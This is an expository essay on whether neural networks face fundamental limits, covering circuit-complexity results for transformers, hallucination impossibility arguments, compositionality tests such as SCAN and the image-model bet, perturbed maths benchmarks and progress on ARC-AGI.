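A network with one hidden layer can compute exclusive-or. Two hidden units each add up the inputs. The first has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The second has a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output unit subtracts the second result from the first and applies a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 only if exactly one input is 1.

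Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers helped, but nobody then had a good way to train them. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and they invited others to find out. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden layers, with exclusive-or as one of their examples. The theorem about single units still holds, but Minsky and Papert's conjecture about multilayer networks was wrong.

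### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The modern counterpart also concerns threshold units. It uses TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of these units can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of units that grows only polynomially with the input's length. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without generating intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is just enough to identify any position in the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical system could use.

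The limit arises because each layer processes all positions at once, so a longer text adds parallel work but no successive steps. This parallelism also makes training at huge scale practical, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar weakness. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that Mamba and related designs do, although these carry a running state through the text and had seemed able to avoid the limit.

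Their standard example is to work out where ball 5 ends up when five balls in a row are rearranged by a long list of instructions, such as "swap balls 1 and 3, swap balls 3 and 5, swap balls 4 and 2". The balls can stand in only 120 orders, so the task needs hardly any memory, but it does seem to need successive steps. A parallel computer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. NC¹ is, roughly, the class of problems that circuits can solve when the number of rounds can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does here.

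David Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-ball problem is as hard as anything in NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses it as a model for tracking changes in general, because other problems in this family can be translated into it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that following a chess game can involve solving the same problem if the notation gives only the squares each piece leaves and reaches. With two balls, it is enough to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for five.

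Nobody has proved that transformers cannot solve the five-ball problem in one pass. The argument that they cannot assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes this as widely believed, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that theorists cannot even rule out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Experiments so far are consistent with the assumption. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers and state-space models with a fixed number of layers did not learn the general task, while a simple recurrent network, which updates its state after every token, learned it with one layer.

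### What changes when the model writes out its steps

A model with a chain of thought can write down the order of the balls after each swap. Starting from 12345, the three swaps above give 32145, then 52143, then 54123, so ball 5 ends in first position. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. The number of successive steps now grows with the length of the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can do any task that requires remembering one of a fixed number of states, including the task with the five balls. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the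 problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The theorem therefore limits what models can do when they answer at once, but it mostly doesn't contradict the more moderate optimists, who already expected models to need longer reasoning.

These positive results have limits too. They assume an idealised form of attention and show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may take too much computation. Experiments, such as those on multi-step puzzles, are needed to measure how reliably trained models follow long procedures.

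There is also no fixed budget of steps after which extra thinking stops helping. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least the input length n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

Here CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in about r(n) written steps. The sign ⊊ means that transformers with the larger budget can solve every problem they can solve with the smaller one, and at least one more. A weaker version is easy to derive. A computer can simulate t written steps in about t³ operations, and a transformer can simulate t operations in about t written steps. If transformers could solve no more problems with t⁹ written steps than with t, computers could solve no more with t⁹ operations than with t³, and the time hierarchy theorem of 1965 rules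 that out. Le and colleagues then sharpened the result by adding filler to the inputs. This theorem needs no unproved assumption, unlike the limit on immediate answers, but ordinary computers face the same kind of hierarchy.

A model can fail at a task that resembles one in a circuit-theory theorem for reasons the theorem does not cover. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) showed models 12-second videos in which three identical cups, one hiding a ball, changed places five times. All the existing models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Liu and Lee also proved that tracking five or more identical objects is as hard as the five-ball problem. But this result does not apply to two or three cups, so it cannot explain why the models failed with both. Their accuracy fell sharply after a single swap, and although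 Gemini 3 Pro wrote out a sequence of swaps, it misperceived which cups had moved. Written steps clearly helped another model, Molmo2, which scored above 90% after Liu and Lee trained it to write down the objects' paths.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Circuit theorems concern what a finished network can compute, but Iris van Rooij and five colleagues address training in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that a program could in principle behave like a person, but argue that finding one by learning from data is intractable, meaning the time required grows too fast for any realistic computer.

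In the formal version of the problem, an engineer can sample situations and people's responses to them. The engineer must find a program, below some maximum length, whose responses are human-like noticeably more often than chance. This requirement is weak, so a proof that nobody can meet it would be remarkable.

The proof assumes that a fast learning method always succeeds at this, and applies it to a problem already known to be hard. The problem is to tell whether a short program predicts a set of data perfectly or no short program does much better than chance, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. The learning method would make this easy, because one could run it and check whether the resulting program beats chance on fresh samples. But the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If no fast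 method exists for that family, the learning method cannot exist either.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, objected the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The reduction needs a learner that can handle data constructed from hard problems, while an engineer needs one that can handle human behaviour. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases that suit real learning systems to some data better than others.

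This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a forecast. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that even for a network of three threshold units, deciding whether any weights fit an arbitrary set of examples is NP-complete. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights, because their data is not arbitrary and an approximate fit is good enough. Guerzhoy's reply does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn, though, so the question still depends on evidence from actual training runs.

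### Must language models state falsehoods?

A language model hallucinates when it confidently states a falsehood. In *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued that no computable model can avoid hallucinations entirely. Their main tool is Georg Cantor's method of diagonalisation. They list all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

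A more practical argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They reasoned that when many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear, and that a model trained to produce plausible text will fill these gaps with plausible dates.

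Kalai and colleagues nevertheless deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A program with a database of known answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never states a falsehood. They blame the usual grading for discouraging this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing always pays. They propose telling the model a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model with probability p of being right then expects

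p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points and should abstain. A model that abstained from everything would be perfectly truthful and useless, so the reply does not show that a useful model can know everything it is asked. It does show that ignorance need not turn into falsehood.

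### Two recent impossibility claims

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents hallucination as one of five limitations that scaling cannot remove. Its first proof is the diagonal argument, which works only because it defines "truth" as whatever contradicts the listed models. The argument does not show that medicine or history contains questions whose answers are determined this way. This truth function is also computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that they need truth to be defined outside the set of models, but still conclude that hallucination-free language models are mathematically impossible.

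They also claim that every model fails infinitely often, by pairing question k with model number k mod (k + 1). That remainder is always k, so the construction as printed still gives each model only one failure. This is easy to fix with a sequence such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, which returns to every model infinitely often, but the argument would still depend on the premise about truth.

Another of their theorems uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program, so any model that always answers yes or no must make infinitely many errors. A model that can also answer "unknown" could avoid errors by running each program for a minute, then answering "yes" if it stopped and "unknown" otherwise.

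The paper's last theorem says that learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts requires at least about (m/ε²) · log(m/δ) examples, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. The proof takes a formula for how many examples are *enough* and treats it as the number *necessary*. If every example states a fact correctly and all facts are equally likely to come up, about m · ln(m/δ) examples are enough to see each one. For a million facts and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 18 million examples. The theorem's figure, ignoring its unspecified constant, is 184 billion at an ε of 1%. A model does have to encounter arbitrary facts somewhere, but the birthday example already showed that.

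*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) makes its claim about syllogisms, two-premise arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". To reach the symbolic level, a system must recognise every valid form and produce counterexamples to the invalid ones. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related demand of networks in 1988.

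Dong and colleagues argue that training data cannot distinguish all 24 valid forms. Their evidence is the table of circle diagrams used to train Euler Net, an image network. "Some A are B" fits several arrangements of circles, so the table merges forms that are worded differently. This flaw comes from encoding the forms as diagrams and does not arise when they are written as sentences.

For language models, the argument relies on softmax, the function that makes the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. Both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow from the premises above (if there are any As), but a model cannot give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. However, these probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each word, not how confident it is that a conclusion follows. A model that wrote each word half the time would always be right, and it could also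 answer "yes" if asked about each conclusion separately.

A more interesting premise is that perception and deduction make conflicting demands on a network. Recognising objects often means filling in hidden parts, whereas deduction must not add anything to the premises. Euler Net sometimes behaved as if images contained circles that weren't there. It scored only 56% on randomly drawn circles, but training it on its own errors raised this to 97.8%. Dong and colleagues treat the remaining gap as evidence of a permanent limit, though 20 rounds of training on one small system cannot establish that. They also argue, correctly, that training can never cover every ambiguous image, since there is always another partial circle between those already labelled, but people would hesitate over some of those images too.

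Their final premise is that learning stops at 100% accuracy, so a system can never progress from correct answers to real logic. But a model's training loss can keep falling after all its answers are right, because its probabilities can still improve. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, all 256 forms of syllogism in four different wordings. It judged 98% to 100% of them correctly, but only 90% to 93% with a correct explanation as well. The missing explanations are a real weakness, but one that developers can measure and train on. On syllogisms written with ordinary words, the smaller GPT-5-nano got both the answer and the explanation right 62.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% for GPT-5. That improvement fits poorly with the paper's argument about the limits of scaling.

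### How to read an impossibility proof

A theorem about the worst case may not hold for typical cases. Satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve industrial examples with millions of variables. Input length matters too, because Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies to perfect answers on sufficiently long inputs, which may have to be very long. If each round of combining swaps took two layers, a 40-layer transformer could in principle track the five balls through about a million swaps in one pass.

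Another check is whether the theorem covers only the model or the whole system, including its tools. A model that can run code can track the balls with a few lines of Python, and one that can search a database doesn't have to memorise birthdays. Tools don't help with the halting problem, because no program can solve it. Readers may dispute whether success with tools counts as success for deep learning, but an employer who wants the work done will care about the whole system.

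The last step is to check whether the theorem's limit also applies to people. High-level machine intelligence means matching people, so a limit that people share doesn't rule it out. People cannot solve the halting problem in general or memorise unlimited arbitrary facts, and they would also need to follow a thousand swaps step by step. They also don't reason at the symbolic level that Dong and colleagues require. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted 71% of invalid syllogisms when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it wasn't.

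## Can neural networks recombine familiar parts in new ways?

Compositionality is the ability to understand or build new combinations from known parts and rules. A person who has just learned the invented verb "to dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice and then dax again". Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack this ability.

### John loves Mary

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the philosophers' case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity.

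A system built on symbols easily explains why someone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". It stores the thought as a structure such as LOVES(John, Mary), with one slot for the lover and another for the loved. Its rules apply whatever fills the slots, so swapping the names gives the other thought. A neural network has no such slots in its design. In the simplest case, one unit stands for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and a designer could include the first without the second. A network might happen to have both thoughts, but its design doesn't explain why a network with one should have the other.

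Fodor and Pylyshyn were trying to explain the human mind, and *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* allows that a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are a poor theory of thought, and if they explain it by implementing symbols, they don't rival the symbolic theory. The second possibility is awkward for a psychologist, but an engineer would welcome a trained network that implemented symbols. The prospects of deep learning therefore depend on whether training makes networks behave systematically.

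Gary Marcus argued in the late 1990s, and later in his book *The Algebraic Mind*, that neural networks lacked variables, which let a rule such as "copy x" work whatever x stands for. Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he then gave it 1111, it output 1110. Because every training example ended in 0, backpropagation had trained the last output unit to produce 0 every time, and what the other units had learned about copying did not help it. But the examples fit the rule "copy the other digits and end with 0" as well as they fit "copy". People find copying the more natural rule, so the experiment shows a difference in how networks and people generalize when the data fit both rules.

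Large language models easily tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" when the sentence is in the prompt, but they are less reliable at reversing facts they learned in training. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 could name the mothers of celebrities such as Tom Cruise 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the mother only 33% of the time.

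### Learning to jump

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument using SCAN, a small language they invented with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Each command translates into exactly one sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, in 180 configurations and varied which commands they held out for testing.

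| Commands kept back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Every combination that uses "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination that uses "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the training data included many repetitions of "jump" by itself and every combination of the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The networks still could not translate "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had many examples of how it is used.

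Lake and Baroni examined a network's internal representations to find out why it had failed. The network represented "run" much like "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The command closest to "jump" scored 0.15. The network had therefore not learned that "jump" was the same kind of command as "run", and it did not apply what it had learned about "run" to "jump".

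They read the result as a limit because the training data contained everything needed to infer the rule

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

A learner with this rule needs only the meaning of "jump" to handle "jump twice". The networks improved gradually. With 8 different combinations using "jump" in the training data, the best model got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The networks did generalise, but they needed far more examples than a learner with the rule would. Lake and Baroni suggested that this might help explain why networks need so much data.

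*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found a similar failure when all the words were familiar and only the combination, such as "jump around right", was new. Other results were more favourable. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reported that well-tuned models with attention generalised to some degree. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a test in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, though their errors showed no pattern to suggest they had learned a rule.

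The "jump" test is also harsh because these networks started with random weights and no prior training on English, so they had little evidence that "jump" was a verb like "walk". Lake and Baroni conceded that the test might be too opaque for this reason. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on many sentences containing "jump". In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a model from the GPT-3 family 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones, and it scored at least 99% on every SCAN split, including the one with longer sequences. SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training, and the examples supplied the strategy. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the 2017 failure as a permanent limit on neural networks.

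### Practice with 100,000 grammars

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a standard network could pass most of their own tests. They first measured how systematic people are, a question earlier writers had mostly settled by thought experiment.

In one experiment, 25 people learned an invented language whose outputs were rows of coloured circles. "Dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeated the preceding colour three times. "Blicket" alternated two colours, so "wif blicket dax" gave green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped whatever stood on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gave blue, green, red, green. The participants studied 14 examples and then translated 10 new phrases. They got 80.7% right overall, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they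 had studied.

The network was a transformer with only 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word that meant red in one episode might mean "repeat" in the next, so memorising meanings was useless. The network had to learn to infer meanings from the examples in each episode and combine them. Lake and Baroni then froze its weights and tested it on the same language as the participants, whose grammar they had kept out of training. Its sampled answers were right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on longer outputs.

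The network's accuracy closely matched people's partly because the training targets deliberately included typical human mistakes at about the human rate. When Lake and Baroni took the network's most probable answer instead of sampling, their most systematic run got everything right. They also used a related method on SCAN, shuffling the meanings of words during training, and had an error rate of 0.22% on the "jump" test, compared with 99.27% for an ordinary transformer trained without the shuffling.

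Lake and Baroni largely accept the objection that the training supplied the skill. Their network succeeds when a new episode resembles the ones it practised on, and they say that this kind of training alone won't enable a standard network to handle other kinds of episode. The network got every answer wrong on the SCAN test with longer sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. People practise too. Children get better at learning words as they grow up, and algebra takes years of schooling. But Lake and Baroni also point out that no child learns language from 100,000 random grammars.

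The study therefore refutes the claim that an ordinary network can't behave systematically, but Fodor and Pylyshyn can still make the narrower point that the architecture doesn't guarantee it. An optimist must also argue that ordinary text, with its new words and odd combinations, gives large models the same practice without anyone arranging it. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests suggested that systematicity was still a challenge for GPT-4, or at least an open question.

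### A fox wearing lipstick

Image generators made the argument easy to see. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, could turn a caption into a striking picture but often combined the parts wrongly. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the system 14 captions designed to expose weaknesses and generated ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one completely correct image, but no caption produced ten correct images.

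The model usually included every object when a caption named only two or three, but it did poorly at depicting the relations between them. For one caption, none of its ten images showed a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car and the car above a toaster. For another, it showed a New England maple without leaves in January but never put the man in the tree's shadow. It also had trouble with numbers, and it gave umbrellas to several couples when the caption called for couples without them. Marcus and colleagues noted that the right standard depends on the purpose, since an artist can choose the best of ten images but a safety-critical system has to be right every time.

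Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought a slightly better language model would fix most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that they went to the heart of the matter, because combining things correctly required an internal model of the world. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth
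- an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a model got at least three prompts right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

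Alexander claimed victory after three months in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes for Google's Imagen, which would not generate people and had produced robots instead. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then asked ten of its raters to check the images. Only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew his claim. The raters split evenly over whether the thing near the llama's tail was a bell, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer.

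Others were overconfident too. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, but the answer was no. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts when Surge checked it in January 2024. By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 had passed three according to Alexander, and four according to *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*.

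On the final day, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that Gwern Branwen, whom the two had chosen as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander concluded that "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns. He also admitted that GPT-4o failed on a harder prompt, in which the fox wore lipstick, held a basketball, read a newspaper with a specific headline and had the raven with the key on its shoulder. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once.

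In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they or variations on them could have entered the training data. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

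Marcus is right that five prompts can't establish a general ability. But contamination is unlikely to fully explain GPT-4o's success, because he found that the model could also draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and he rated it markedly better than DALL-E 2. The three errors in his first stage picture all concern how many parts something has. They look like a weakness with unusual bodies and counts that gets worse with longer prompts, rather than a total inability to combine things. Vitor's prediction was the least accurate, since he had said that even the original problem would require something close to full intelligence.

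Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but easy examples of failure keep disappearing. In 2022 he had made a horse riding an astronaut into a standard test for image models. Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. One picture doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but the model is unlikely to have copied this combination of three relations from a photograph.

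### Five small kiwis

GSM8K is a popular test made up of school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They kept the numbers in a similar range so that the arithmetic would not get much harder. They also made versions with extra conditions that affected the answer, and others with an irrelevant remark.

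The percentages of correct answers for four of the 25 models were:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the best models. Many smaller ones lost several points, which could mean that the original problems had leaked into their training data. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the drops are not significant under a test that treats the original 100 problems as a sample too. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their own test but acknowledged that their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

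The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most of the models tested still made this kind of mistake when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not genuinely reason.

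The scores do not fully support that conclusion. School problems rarely include irrelevant details, so it is usually right to assume that every number matters. The study also did not test children, who can make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Of 97 pupils, 76 calculated an answer from the numbers. Some of the models' errors are harder to excuse. When asked what a shopper should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices.

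The comparison between models supports the moderate optimists. GPT-4o scored about 32 points lower on problems with the irrelevant remark than on those with new names and numbers, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 15 points lower. With two extra conditions, o1-preview's score did not drop. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

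In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), a harder version of the test, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered difficult competition problems just enough that the original solution method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini and 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Part of the drop may be because the altered problems were harder, but the models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. Models had made much the same mistake on the kiwi problem, and it persisted in models that could solve far more difficult mathematics.

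## Can they work out rules they have never seen?

The models tested in *MATH-Perturb* often used a familiar method on a problem where it no longer worked. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, designed a test on which familiar methods should help little. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

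In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill and calling it intelligence. A high score at chess shows skill at chess, and a developer can buy almost any amount of a particular skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. His formula averages over many tasks. Without its weights, each task contributes

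generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training cases. Chollet measures this by comparing the shortest program that solves the task with the shortest program that handles the training cases, and asking how much of the first is missing from the second. A chess program with a stored answer for every position would play perfectly, but the generalisation difficulty would be zero, so chess would add nothing to its intelligence.

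Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. Chollet therefore built a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the idea that objects hold together. Every solver gets the same few examples.

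Here is a puzzle from the public training set, with two of its five examples. A # is a coloured square and a dot is a black one.

```
Example 1

# . #        # . # . . . # . #
. . .   ->   . . . . . . . . .
. # .        . # . . . . . # .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . # . # . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . # . . . .

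Example 2

. . .        . . . . . . . . .
. . #   ->   . . . . . . . . .
# . #        . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . #
             . . . . . . # . #
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . # . . . . . #
             # . # . . . # . #

Test

# . #
# . #   ->   ?
# # .
```

The rule is to replace each coloured square with a copy of the whole small grid, and each black square with an empty block. The test answer therefore has six copies, at the top left, top right, middle left, middle right, bottom left and bottom centre. A solver has to produce the entire grid, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong.

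### Why Chollet expected language models to fail

In Chollet's view, a language model learns a huge number of small procedures from its training text, then retrieves and blends those that fit the prompt. This works well when the problem resembles something in the text. A larger model knows more procedures, so it scores higher on ordinary benchmarks, but it is no better at putting together a new procedure on the spot. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises the August 2024 keynote in which he made this case and dismissed apparent progress on some of the models' weaknesses as superficial, brittle fixes. Two months earlier, when Patel asked him why the best language model wouldn't master ARC within a year, he replied that the question was empirical but that he doubted it would.

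The scores supported him at the time. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o got 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in scale. In 2020 a contestant reached about 20% without a neural network, using a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. Ordinary people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles when Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University tested them in 2024.

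In December 2024 OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3. Willison (2024) reprinted Chollet's announcement that o3 had scored 75.7% on puzzles the public had not seen, within a $10,000 compute limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and said that everybody's intuitions about AI would need updating.

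o3 had practised the format before the test, because OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public training puzzles, which are meant for that purpose. The better score was also extremely expensive, because o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests and an annual contest, first put the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the foundation had raised its estimate to as much as $30,000. The o3 that OpenAI released that month was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

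Chollet has since played down what passing ARC-AGI-1 means. In a 2025 statement that Willison also reprinted, he called it the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and said that passing it showed only that a system had some of this ability. He had claimed more in his 2019 paper, where he wrote that a human-level ARC solver would let people program a computer for a wide range of tasks just by showing it a handful of demonstrations.

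### From 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, or makes a rule depend on context. In one type, the number of holes in a shape determines which colour to use, and the solver has to work out the code from the examples. Chollet and his co-authors dropped puzzles that a program could solve by trying everything, and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Their paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), reports a score of 3.0% for o3. In July 2026, the foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series* reported 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

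Part of the increase came from better reasoning models, and much of the rest from two techniques that adapt a system to one puzzle at a time.

Program search treats the rule as a short program to be found. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, kept those that turned the example inputs into the right outputs, and got 50% on a public set. Later systems run a candidate program on the examples, show the model where the output is wrong, and ask for a revision. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this a refinement loop and describes it as the defining theme of 2025. The company Poetiq used one to raise Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, although the cost per puzzle rose from under a dollar to about $30. The loop depends on having examples to test each program against, and many real problems offer no such check.

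Training at test time adapts the network's weights to each puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has three examples. The system hides the output of one, trains the network to predict it from the other two, and does the same for each example in turn. Rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids provides more practice examples. After a short run of gradient descent, the network attempts the test grid. The winner of the 2025 contest combined this method with large numbers of computer-generated practice puzzles. ARC Prize reported that it scored 24% at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle.

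These methods do not need a large model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learned from the public training puzzles and from the examples in the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle had its own learned label so that the network could tell the rules apart. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a recursive network with 7 million parameters that competed with far larger models.

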